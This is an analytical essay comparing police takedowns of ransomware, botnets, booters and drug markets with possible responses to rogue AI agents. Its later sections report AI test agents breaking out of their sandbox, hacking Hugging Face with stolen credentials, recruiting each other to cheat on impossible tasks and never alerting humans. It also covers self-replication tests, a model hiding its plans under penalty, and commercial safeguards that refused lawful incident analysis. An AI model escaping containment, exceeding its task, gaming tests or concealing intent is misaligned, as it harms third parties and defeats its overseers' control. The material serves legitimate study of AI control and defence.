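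The exposure hurt LockBit because its business depends on trust between criminals and some trust from victims. A company has little reason to pay unless it expects the gang to unlock its files and delete the stolen data. The NCA found that LockBit's servers still held data from companies that had paid, and that its decryption tool had failed in some cases. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologized and claimed to have expelled the affiliate responsible, but the records showed that the affiliate had stayed and gone on to build 127 attacks.

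Affiliates learned that LockBit's records could help convict them. They also learned that as many as 114 of the 194 affiliates had paid thousands to join and apparently never received a ransom. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) credits much of the operation's success to this attack on their confidence.

By May the number of active affiliates had fallen to 69, and LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain were down by 73 percent. These figures come from the agency that ran the operation, and they cover less than three months. They also count only LockBit's attacks, so an affiliate who moved to a rival gang would still lower the totals.

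The police action against LockBit did not fully dismantle it. Within a week the gang had opened a new leak site, which it padded with old victims and other gangs' attacks. In December 2025 it listed more than 110 victims under the name LockBit 5.0, but only 48 were new, according to LeMagIT's *Ransomware : comment LockBit met en scène son retour*. Many of the new ones dated from earlier in the autumn, so attacks that seemed to have happened within a few weeks were spread over months.

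LockBit posted 26 and 33 victims in consecutive weeks of June 2026, then between four and ten a week from early August, according to IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026). RansomLook's *Lockbit5*, a tracking page, showed 18 posts in the 30 days to 22 August. In 2023, before the takedown, LockBit averaged about 17 a week. Nobody has verified most of the recent claims, but even if they are all true, the group is usually well below its old level, though it can still have a busy month.

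### Emotet and Operation Endgame

Emotet was a botnet that spread through infected email attachments. Its operators sold other criminals access to the computers it controlled. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over its servers, and the infected computers began connecting to police servers instead. German police used this connection to send out a program that removed Emotet in April.

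Emotet came back that November, when another botnet, Trickbot, installed a new version of it on computers Trickbot already controlled. The police had taken away the Emotet operators' infected machines, but the operators still had their skills and a business partner. Emotet sent large waves of malicious email again in 2022, then went mostly quiet in 2023.

In May 2024, police in Europe and North America began Operation Endgame, which attacks several connected services at once to try to prevent this kind of rescue.

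| Phase | Some of the targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SmokeLoader, Trickbot | More than 100 servers, four arrests |
| May 2025 | Qakbot, DanaBot, Trickbot | About 300 servers, 650 domains, 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | More than 1,025 servers, 20 domains, one arrest |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 servers, 142 domains, over €41 million frozen |
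| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 servers, 257 domains |

Some names appear twice in the table, a sign of how hard it is to shut down a criminal network permanently. BornCity's *Operations Endgame, DanaBot-Net and Raptor disrupt infrastructure for ransomware attacks and more* reports that the second phase was aimed partly at successor groups that had emerged after the first. Police targeted StealC in June 2026 but still found and took another 102 of its servers in November, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026).

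Server counts measure how much the police seized, not how much crime the seizures prevented. The November 2025 phase took three times as many servers as the next one, but it did not necessarily do three times as much good. Centrum.cz's *Operace Endgame rozbila zázemí tří malwarů, které kradly hesla nepozorovaně* also noted that police announced no arrests in June 2026, so the people who had run the seized machines apparently remained free to set up new ones.

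### Measuring takedowns of attack-for-hire sites

The best measurements come from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Sites called "booters" sell these attacks for a few dollars, often to teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Researchers count the attacks as they happen by running decoy machines that booters mistake for useful equipment.

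Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), estimated how far attacks fell below the level they would have expected from the season and the long-term trend:

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man involved in the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
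| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The forum had closed its booter section after a phone call from an FBI agent. Losing the place where booters advertised apparently did more lasting harm to the trade than losing one large booter. Payment services can do similar harm by closing booters' accounts. After PayPal closed the accounts of vDOS, only 11 percent of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin.

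The researchers found the dips in the data first and then matched them to events. The period included more than a dozen publicized arrests, takedowns and court cases, so one or two matches could be coincidences. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the FBI's operation with different data, from internet providers and a large traffic exchange, and also found that attacks fell only temporarily.

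Google adverts were one of the cheapest measures and worked unusually well. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA used them to warn British users who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months, while attacks on American targets kept rising. Collier and his colleagues called the reduction lasting, but attacks on British targets jumped again in August.

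Police then tried a larger campaign, whose effects Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Police seized 49 booter domains in December 2022 and another 13 in May 2023. The NCA also set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them that they were breaking the law.

Twenty-five of the 48 booters hit in the first wave came back, typically within a day. Those that came back under new addresses lost 80 to 90 percent of their visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent, but only for about six weeks. All 11 booters hit in the second wave returned, typically within two days, and that wave had no clear effect on attacks.

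Even the six weeks may overstate the effect of the police action, because attacks also dipped around Christmas 2021, when there had been no takedown. The number of attacks recovered although the old sites never regained their visitors, so customers had probably found new suppliers. This is displacement again, and it happened much faster than coca growers can move to another country.

Some of the change may last longer. Users of one hacking forum once mocked the British police as incompetent, but by 2023 more of them feared arrest. *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper post from the Cambridge group behind much of this research, argues that police can't eliminate booters but would still achieve something if they turned a casual tool for teenagers into a niche service for committed criminals.

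### Closing drug markets and impersonating them

Online drug markets give police a different opportunity because a seller's reviews are worth money. These markets run on hidden parts of the internet, where buyers don't know who the sellers are, so they rely on seller ratings.

In November 2014 Operation Onymous closed nine markets at once. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?*, found that sellers and buyers adapted and that the effect was limited in time and scope. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* followed 39 markets and estimated that the number of sellers fell by 627 after Onymous and by 910 after the largest market, Evolution, closed in March 2015. Evolution closed without police involvement when its operators disappeared with their customers' money, which suggests that an adversary without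 rules can do more damage to its own side than a large police operation.

In 2017 Dutch and American police exploited this dependence on trust. After German police arrested the two administrators of Hansa, one of the biggest markets, Dutch police secretly took it over in June. They altered its code to collect more evidence and copied its database as it changed, according to IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018). On 4 July the FBI closed AlphaBay, the largest market. Many of its users moved to Hansa, which the police kept running until they closed it on 20 July.

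Van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues report in *Examining the effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market* that the next large market, Dream Market, nearly doubled its users to almost 16,000 in eight months. The operation did not stop the trade, but it changed how some sellers behaved. Of the sellers who moved to Dream Market from the closed markets, 54 percent kept their old name and encryption keys, because they would have lost their reputation under a new identity. TNW (2017) reported that many more newcomers arrived with new identities after the police revealed that they had been running Hansa.

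Sellers who change identity lose their reputation. A seller with 2,000 good reviews who takes a new name looks the same to buyers as a swindler who registered yesterday, so he has to cut his prices or wait for customers to trust him. Chua (2021) likewise found that police impersonating Hansa's administrators eroded trust among market users, while simply closing AlphaBay did not.

The method also required the police to let thousands of drug sales go ahead for almost a month while they ran Hansa. Van Wegberg and his colleagues left the legality of the operation to the courts. Online drug markets kept coming back. When European police closed one called Archetyp in June 2025, it had more than half a million users and over 17,000 listings, according to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*.

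### Is there less ransomware?

The number of victims named on leak sites has risen since Cronos. The security company NCC Group counted 7,874 attacks in 2025, 50 percent more than the year before, according to Techzine's *2025 was a new record year for ransomware*. Rowe's *Ransomware report* gives figures from another company, Searchlight Cyber, which counted 7,458 victims, an increase of 30 percent, and 124 active groups, 73 of them new. LockBit had dropped out of NCC's top ten, and a group called Qilin led with 1,022 attacks.

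Ransom payments, by contrast, fell. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and roughly a third less in 2024. Its first estimate for 2025 was close to the 2024 level.

Both trends can occur together because gangs mainly list victims who refuse to pay. Suppose gangs attack 100 companies one year and 60 pay, so the leak sites list the other 40. The next year they attack 80 and 20 pay, so the sites list 60. The number of listed victims has risen by half, although attacks fell by a fifth and payments by two-thirds.

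Neither measure is reliable on its own. Gangs invent or recycle victims, as LockBit did, and companies that pay quickly may never appear in any count. Chainalysis can count only payments to accounts it has linked to criminals, so its totals for recent years tend to grow as it links more accounts.

The fall in payments is the better sign for the police, since the gangs want money. The timing fits Cronos, and companies that read about LockBit keeping their competitors' data after being paid had less reason to pay. But companies were also making better backups, and in March 2024 the leaders of ALPHV, another large gang, shut it down after apparently keeping a $22 million ransom that they owed to an affiliate. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes as clearly as the booter studies separated the effects of takedowns from seasonal changes.

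### Permission to enter private computers

Taking over a botnet's servers doesn't clean the computers it has infected. Vu and colleagues note that millions of machines were still infected with Conficker, one of the largest botnets, years after defenders had cut it off from its operators. Asking owners to remove the malware had not been enough.

A police officer who deletes malware from a stranger's computer without permission may be committing the same offence as the hacker who installed it. Governments have dealt with this by asking judges for authority. Since December 2016, an American judge has been able to issue one warrant covering infected computers in five or more court districts. Before then, investigators might have needed a separate warrant in each district.

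In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant to remove back doors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers. The judge let the FBI tell the owners afterwards, since a public warning could have alerted the hackers. The FBI did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malicious software, so an owner who did nothing could be hacked again.

The operation against Qakbot in August 2023 was much bigger. The FBI redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers, which sent the infected computers a program that removed them from the botnet. The FBI had found about 700,000 infected machines, more than 200,000 of them in the United States. Qakbot's operators rebuilt, and it was a target again in May 2025, according to Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*.

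Private companies can get similar help from civil courts. In June 2026 Microsoft used the RICO Act, the law that American prosecutors had used against the Mafia, to sue people it accused of running Amadey and StealC. ITPro's *'This operation marked a shift in strategy'* explained that Microsoft could treat the two services as one conspiracy because they shared servers. Court orders let Microsoft disrupt more than 200 command servers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers*, and it cut the criminals off from over 18,000 victims' computers. A flaw that researchers had found in StealC's control panel also helped with the disruption.

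In the same month, police cleaned 14,971 infected websites, including those of restaurants and car repair shops. Dutch police fixed weaknesses in some of these sites and informed the owners, according to The Brussels Times' *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting 'cybercrime-as-a-service' networks*.

Byrnes doubts that anyone would let a defensive AI take control of a hundred thousand strangers' computers. In these cases, courts let human investigators do something on that scale, but for a narrow purpose and usually after months of preparation during which the botnet was doing harm. The courts also approved a program that investigators could test beforehand and describe to a judge, which would be harder with an AI system that chose its methods as it went along.

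### Russia's refusal to extradite

Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, and its police have mostly ignored gangs that leave Russian victims alone. Many ransomware programs check a computer's language settings and shut down if they find Russian. Russia gives these gangs a refuge, as a camp across the border does for guerrillas. There have been exceptions. In January 2022, Russian authorities arrested several members of the REvil gang after a request from the United States, but this cooperation largely ended when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

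Collier and his colleagues thought their data showed the effect of Russia's policy, because the Webstresser takedown did not significantly reduce attacks on targets in Russia. The evidence for this is thin, because the takedown had no significant effect in Britain either, and attacks in Russia fell by about a third after the FBI's operation of December 2018.

If police can't arrest a gang's leader, they can make others less willing to do business with him. The sanctions on Khoroshev make it illegal for American, British and Australian companies to pay him without permission. An insurer may refuse to cover a LockBit ransom, and an affiliate who wants to be paid has a reason to work with someone else. *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "infrastructural policing" for this kind of work, which targets the services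 and relationships that criminals depend on.

Criminals can evade sanctions by hiding who they are. The United States sanctioned Evil Corp, a Russian group, in December 2019. The group responded by changing the name of its ransomware several times and then by using other gangs' tools, including LockBit's, so that victims wouldn't know whom they were paying. More than six years later, Europol linked Evil Corp to SocGholish, one of the botnet services police attacked in June 2026.

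Exposing a suspect works slowly, but it can confine him to Russia. Rostislav Panev, a dual Russian and Israeli citizen who had written software for LockBit, was living in Israel when police arrested him in August 2024. Israel extradited him to the United States in March 2025. Khoroshev remains free, but he would run the same risk in any country that extradites to the United States.

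## Incidents and exercises with AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills on computers it had tried to isolate from the internet. For several days the agents behaved as rogue AIs, while Hugging Face had to defend itself within the law.

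### The intrusion at Hugging Face

For more than a week, neither company had the whole picture.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents misusing an internal server during a hacking test, and the staff on call advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have gained administrator control of that server, and takes it offline |
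| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 11 July | Agents begin running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intruder has affected its data |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face passwords among its agents' files, and the two companies compare notes |
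| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own agents were responsible |

According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also copied four private collections of code. The damage to customers seems to have been small. Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach* relays the company's finding that the only customer content the agents reached was solutions to hacking challenges, in five datasets.

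Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company caught the intrusion with its own AI, a language model that sorts security alerts, when several alerts together pointed to a break-in. Staff then closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen passwords and informed the police. All of this was lawful, and no rule seems to have slowed the response. The weekend may have slowed it, because the agents got in on a Saturday and Hugging Face shut them out on the Monday. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

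Hugging Face was only partly responsible for ending the attack, because most of the activity had already died down by the time it locked the agents out. The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research. They found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. They thought something outside the agents had probably ended those runs, but didn't know what.

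The agents were also not trying to do harm. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found that the agents often worked around automated security checks but rarely wrote about avoiding detection by people. An adversary that wanted to stay hidden or cause damage would have been harder to deal with.

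OpenAI had better chances to prevent the intrusion than Hugging Face did. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to stop its own tests, whereas Japanese law had kept the police from watching Aum Shinrikyo before its attacks. OpenAI admitted in its report that its security leaders had not understood the importance of the agents' messages to one another.

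### Safeguards that blocked the defender

To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. It first gave the logs to leading commercial models, but the logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The work took hours, and Hugging Face said it would usually take days.

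Hugging Face called this an asymmetry, since no usage policy had bound the attacker. The law allowed the company to read its own logs, but a supplier's rule stopped it. The rule failed because it depended on the text of a request and not on who sent it.

Suppose a provider receives 1,000 requests containing attack code, 950 from defenders and 50 from attackers. A filter based only on the code can't distinguish the two groups, so blocking all 50 attackers means refusing all 950 defenders too. If the provider instead checks who is asking, and approves 80 percent of the defenders and 4 percent of the attackers, it helps 760 defenders and two attackers.

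METR's investigation comes close to testing this. Its researchers used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and thought. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking also hindered them until OpenAI switched the safeguards off for the investigation, which the researchers called crucial to their work. Hugging Face had also tried to analyse the attack with a commercial company's model, but in METR's case OpenAI knew who the researchers were and had agreed to the work.

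Dropping the safeguards for everyone would have removed a useful protection. OpenAI had turned them off for its hacking tests to measure the models' full abilities. METR thought the safeguards would probably have blocked many of the actions the agents took in the attack. In OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, models were less than 1 percent as likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the software and instructions of its coding product. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but METR's assessment also suggests that the safeguards help.

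So the handicap came mainly from a rule that provided no way to identify lawful defenders. Hugging Face took a similar view, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures". It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, which also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data from going to an outside company.

That advice suits a company with powerful computers and expert staff better than it suits a hospital or a small shop. It also works only while freely available models are good enough for the job, and attackers can download those models too. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reported that the security company ThreatDown had counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers advertised them as free of safeguards. People had downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. A commercial provider's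 refusal hurts the defender more than the attacker if one of these models can do the attacker's work, but it still protects people if only the best commercial models can.

### Access for responders since July

After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, an existing programme that makes its models refuse fewer requests from approved defenders. OpenAI says members still may not steal data, create or spread malicious software, or run destructive or unauthorized tests. These rules don't prohibit reading the logs of an attack, so an approved member should in principle be able to do what Hugging Face could not. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for using its models and invited applications from teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

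SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* noted that Anthropic restricts its most capable hacking models through its own programme, Project Glasswing. In June, before the intrusion, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that AI companies were starting to help decide which defenders could use the most advanced tools.

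Approval in advance doesn't help a company that discovers an intruder before applying and has no time to prove who it is. The providers could offer emergency access to anyone who reports an attack, but attackers would then pose as victims.

Accountability is also an issue. The FBI had to persuade a judge before removing malware from strangers' computers, whereas a defender who wants fuller use of a commercial model needs the agreement of its supplier, which can refuse for business reasons and may have no duty to explain its decision.

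### How the agents recruited each other

In ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI was running, an agent must break into a piece of software by using one particular flaw. Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so they discovered one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They began to use a shared message board that nobody had authorized.

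METR found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files to the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But among those that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90 percent joined it.

Most of the agents joined without orders, drawn by early success much as donors are drawn to an insurgency. Participation jumped from about 20 percent to over 90 percent after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Of 100 agents that METR looked at from the busiest hour, 97 joined to learn how the test would score them, 25 because they had an assignment from another agent, and 21 to help the group. Many had several reasons. An AI system sorted the reasons, and the researchers had little time to check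 its work.

Some recruitment was more deliberate. One leading agent handed out roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. It made some agents "recruiters", who looked for others with little computing budget left and tried to persuade them to run risky experiments. An experiment could ruin the volunteer's result, but the other agents would learn from it. Recruiters sometimes applied pressure. One told a reluctant agent that its score was already worthless and that its sacrifice would save hundreds of others.

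METR did not notice agents free-riding, or leaving the work to others while hoping to share the benefits. Free-riding is a constant problem for rebel movements, since a farmer who stays at home benefits from a victory as much as one who fights. The agents' training may explain the difference, because OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be persistent and to work with other agents.

The agents had trouble trusting one another. They sometimes ignored requests to hold off, undid each other's work, and posted under the wrong name by mistake. For most of the attack, no agent could be sure who had written a message. Some began to sign their messages in a way that others could check, but not until 13 July. A defender who had found the board earlier might have been able to send the agents false orders, much as Captain Léger deceived the FLN's commanders in Algeria.

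### Refusals and silence

Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

The agents' restraint could also be oddly selective, and their scruples rarely changed what they did. In one exception, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the other agents for permission. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person.

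None of the agents alerted a human. METR searched all the records it had and found between three and six agents that had considered doing so. Some decided that reporting was not their job. Others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one. Some raised the matter on the message board instead.

Informers have been one of the defender's main advantages over insurgents and criminals, but no agent informed here. Agents might still inform under other conditions. Italy's mafia informers could expect protection and shorter sentences, while these agents had no obvious person to tell and nothing to gain. A laboratory could repeat the test with a clearly marked way to report other agents and count how many use it. Defenders can't rely on agents to inform until somebody shows that this works.

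About 95 percent of the 700 agents ran on the same model, so their actions also do not amount to 700 separate decisions. A different model might have behaved quite differently. The researchers had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, even though it was the other model involved in the attack. They found it too quick to interpret them in the agents' favor, and could not rule out that it had misled the researchers.

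### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Before the intrusion at Hugging Face, RAND had simulated a much worse attack in its Robot Insurgency exercise, in which participants advise the US president on a global cyberattack. RAND ran the exercise four times and published the results in October 2025.

Smith and colleagues found that participants advised different responses depending on whether they thought China, terrorists or a rogue AI was responsible. These responses were incompatible, so the government could not prepare for all three at once. Participants therefore wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly.

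The real attack on Hugging Face suggests how hard it can be to identify who is behind an AI agent. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, but not which model the system used. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents four days later, partly because passwords in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. Both companies wanted the answer and were willing to share evidence. A hostile government would have had reason to hide its role, and a falsely accused government would have had trouble proving its innocence. If American officials had guessed during those four days that a foreign state was responsible, they would have been wrong, because the attack came from an American company's test.

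Many participants doubted that present capabilities would be enough. Some thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI really was the cause, because in the scenario it had already spread through so many systems. This is limited evidence, because the scenario's designers decided how far the AI had spread. An exercise can also show what officials would want to do and where a plan is missing, but not whether their response would work.

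The participants set three priorities: using AI to analyze cyberattacks faster, making critical infrastructure more resilient to attack, and preparing a detailed response plan. Hugging Face needed the first of these nine months later, when the commercial models refused to help. A government could decide now which responders may use which models, and who can approve exceptions in an emergency.

### Tests of self-replication

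An AI system replicates itself when it gets a working copy of its model running somewhere else. To do so without help, it must obtain computing power, copy the large files that contain the model, start the copy, and keep it running. Researchers have tested these steps in controlled settings, where they set up the computers and can stop the experiment at any time.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models had created running copies of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials. The researchers had told the models to replicate and given them suitable software. The copies ran on the same machine as the originals, so the models did not have to steal their own files from a guarded server or find another machine to run on.

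RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divided self-replication into 20 groups of tasks. Given ten attempts at each task, the best of five models succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent computing power and copy files past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Newer models are far more capable, so these results are better read as a minimum for what current models can do.

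A model can pass most of the steps and still fail to complete them all. With a 60 percent chance of passing each of four steps, it gets through all four about 13 percent of the time. But it may need to succeed only once, and in 20 independent attempts the chance of at least one success would be about 94 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because an identity check that stops one copy of the model will probably stop the rest, although agents that share what they learn may find a way round it together.

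These tests also hardly measure whether a copy could survive outside the test environment. It would need a constant supply of computing power, which it would have to pay for or steal without the owner noticing the charges, and companies and police would be looking for it. A test that ends after a few hours can't show whether a copy would last a month under those conditions.

The July agents showed several of the skills that such a copy would need, including finding passwords, taking over other people's machines and sharing discoveries. But their models ran on OpenAI's own computers, and OpenAI shut down the main one on 25 July. The agents stopped when their runs ended, but material they had left in shared storage remained. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found it and used it to regain administrator control of an internal server.

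## Where self-copying AI differs from human insurgents

A finding about insurgents or criminals applies to a rogue AI only if the mechanism behind it does not depend on the adversary being human. Professionals who track human adversaries tend to doubt that much will apply. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in security, open-source investigation and AI safety about how to detect AI systems outside human control. One experienced investigator called the comparison with human threats "more restrictive than helpful". Even a new hacking group backed by Russia has a budget, superiors, legal worries and a political background, so analysts can make good guesses about what it wants. A rogue AI might have none of these, and the investigator likened it to an alien invasion.

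Others were less pessimistic. A human rights investigator thought the comparison useful as long as analysts state which assumptions they are borrowing. Bollinger and colleagues added that an AI working inside a bank or a defence ministry has a known task, access and supervisors, which gives investigators plenty of information to start from. Their study appeared in June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, so the experts were judging a threat that nobody had yet confirmed.

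*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compared 11 families of criminological theory with 18 real incidents involving AI agents. The theories that fit best explain crime by opportunity, which arises when a likely offender finds a suitable target that nobody capable is guarding. These theories can be applied without knowing the offender's motive. Theories that rely on anger, fear of punishment or most social ties fit badly.

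Displacement also seems to occur with AI agents, and much faster. When a security service blocked an agent's download from an Australian health agency, the agent probed the agency's website for a flaw within minutes, then took the same public file from a test server. The 18 incidents include only those that somebody noticed and disclosed, and there is no comparison group of agents that behaved well, so the match can't prove what caused them. Still, technical barriers should stop a program for much the same reason that locks stop burglars, though the threat of punishment may not.

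### Grievance, fear and fatigue

Harsh force against human insurgents can lead a dead fighter's family and friends to join the insurgency. A deleted copy of a program has no family or friends to avenge it, but harsh force would still make people less willing to help the defender. If police seize every server in a building to remove one copy, the next company that finds a copy may not report it.

Something like grievance, though less emotional, may apply to AI agents. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1938 that people under pressure to reach a goal tend to use forbidden means when they have no permitted ones. Many of the July agents had tasks that no model had solved. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend giving agents an approved way to stop when a task can't be done. This should help, but in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, some agents went out of bounds even when their instructions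 were correct.

An AI might resist being switched off even if it has no fear of death. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains that a system can achieve very few goals once it has shut down, so staying on is useful for almost any of them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that such arguments need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they support fears of catastrophe. Even if the argument holds, it only requires that some system keeps pursuing the goal, not that every copy survives. Unlike a guerrilla, who loses everything by dying, a copy that shares its goal with a thousand others could accept deletion if that helped the rest.

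Programs don't get tired either. In four incidents at Anthropic, a single copy of a model kept working for roughly 10 to 34 hours. The defender's side could still grow weary of the war, because Mack's theory is about the strong state's public, which would still be human. Voters would probably object less to deleting software than to killing villagers, but they might object strongly if the campaign shut down services they used or searched their home computers.

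### Threats and bargains

Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that deterrence may make no sense against a powerful rogue AI. Deterrence needs an opponent that notices a threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour, and they doubt that an uncontrolled AI would have the incentives to respond this way. Once it can copy itself and secure its own computing power, economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect.

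They assert this more than they demonstrate it. An AI that pursues a goal might weigh consequences very carefully, and the harder problem is finding a penalty that matters to it. Suppose a rogue has 1,000 copies with the same goal, and an attack would let it start 50 more. Threatening to destroy the attacking copy is useless, because the group would give up one copy to gain 50. But if the attack also raised the chance of losing all 1,000 copies by ten percentage points, the expected loss would be 100 copies, more than the 50 gained. Such a threat works only if the defender treats a rogue more harshly for attacking than for holding back, as Lessing argued about cartels.

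Punishing a model during training can change its behaviour in unintended ways. In an experiment that Lemieux and Abouzeid cite, researchers penalized a model for writing down plans to misbehave. The model learned to hide its intentions and kept misbehaving. Drug dealers adapt similarly when they learn to spot undercover police, though the cause may be quite different.

A negotiated settlement needs someone who can commit the whole group and a way to check that it has disarmed. If identical copies of an AI reason alike, one copy's promise might bind the others better than a guerrilla commander's promise binds his fighters. Checking that the AI had disarmed would be far harder than checking guerrillas. The FMLN hid more than 100 arms stores from UN observers, and a large AI model fits on a portable drive. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments might be unable to prove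 to each other that they had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. A rogue AI that had deleted its copies as promised would have the same trouble proving it.

### Neighbours and leaders

Insurgents eat and sleep among people who can report them. One expert in the interview study pointed out that human hackers also depend on others, because they buy stolen passwords and share servers. A rogue AI could carry out every step of an attack by itself. Police turned LockBit's affiliates against the group, but an AI working alone would have no partners to turn and would use no criminal marketplace that police could watch.

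A self-copying AI would still depend on ordinary businesses. In one of the Anthropic incidents, the model Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish a malicious software package. It tried and failed to find money for a phone number to register one. It then found a disposable email service that the package site had not blocked, and 15 computers installed the package. Lemieux and Abouzeid count the site's incomplete blocklist among the points where an incident could most easily have been stopped.

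Removing a leader should achieve less against copies than against people. Jordan found that groups with fixed jobs and clear succession tend to survive the loss of a leader, and in a group of copies every member can do every job. Destroying a coordinator would remove any plans and notes it had not shared, but its successor would need no training. Copies might also have fewer reasons for conflict than the factions of a cartel, although the July agents sometimes undid each other's work.

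### What copying changes

| Difference from human insurgents | Side it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fast copying | Rogue AI | A copy can start work once its files reach a suitable machine |
| No loss of skill | Rogue AI | The other copies keep everything except what the destroyed one had recently learned |
| No families or morale | Rogue AI | Defenders have no relatives to win over and no exhaustion to wait for |
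| Need for hardware | Defender | Every running copy occupies chips and uses electricity |
| Shared flaws | Defender | A method that stops one copy will probably stop the others |
| Captured copies | Defender | Researchers can study one in detail and repeat their tests |
| No natural constituency | Defender, with doubts | No village, class or ethnic group regards the AI as one of its own |

Researchers can run a captured copy of an AI thousands of times, changing one detail each time. Interrogators can't replay an interview with a captured guerrilla to try another question, and he can lie. Anthropic tested its own models this way after the incidents, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when the company added signs that an attack was unauthorized. Generous and colleagues want to study rogue AI in realistic surroundings on a machine with no outside connection.

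However, a system may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. A rogue AI could also alter its copies so that they no longer share the same flaws, but the altered copies might then pursue different goals.

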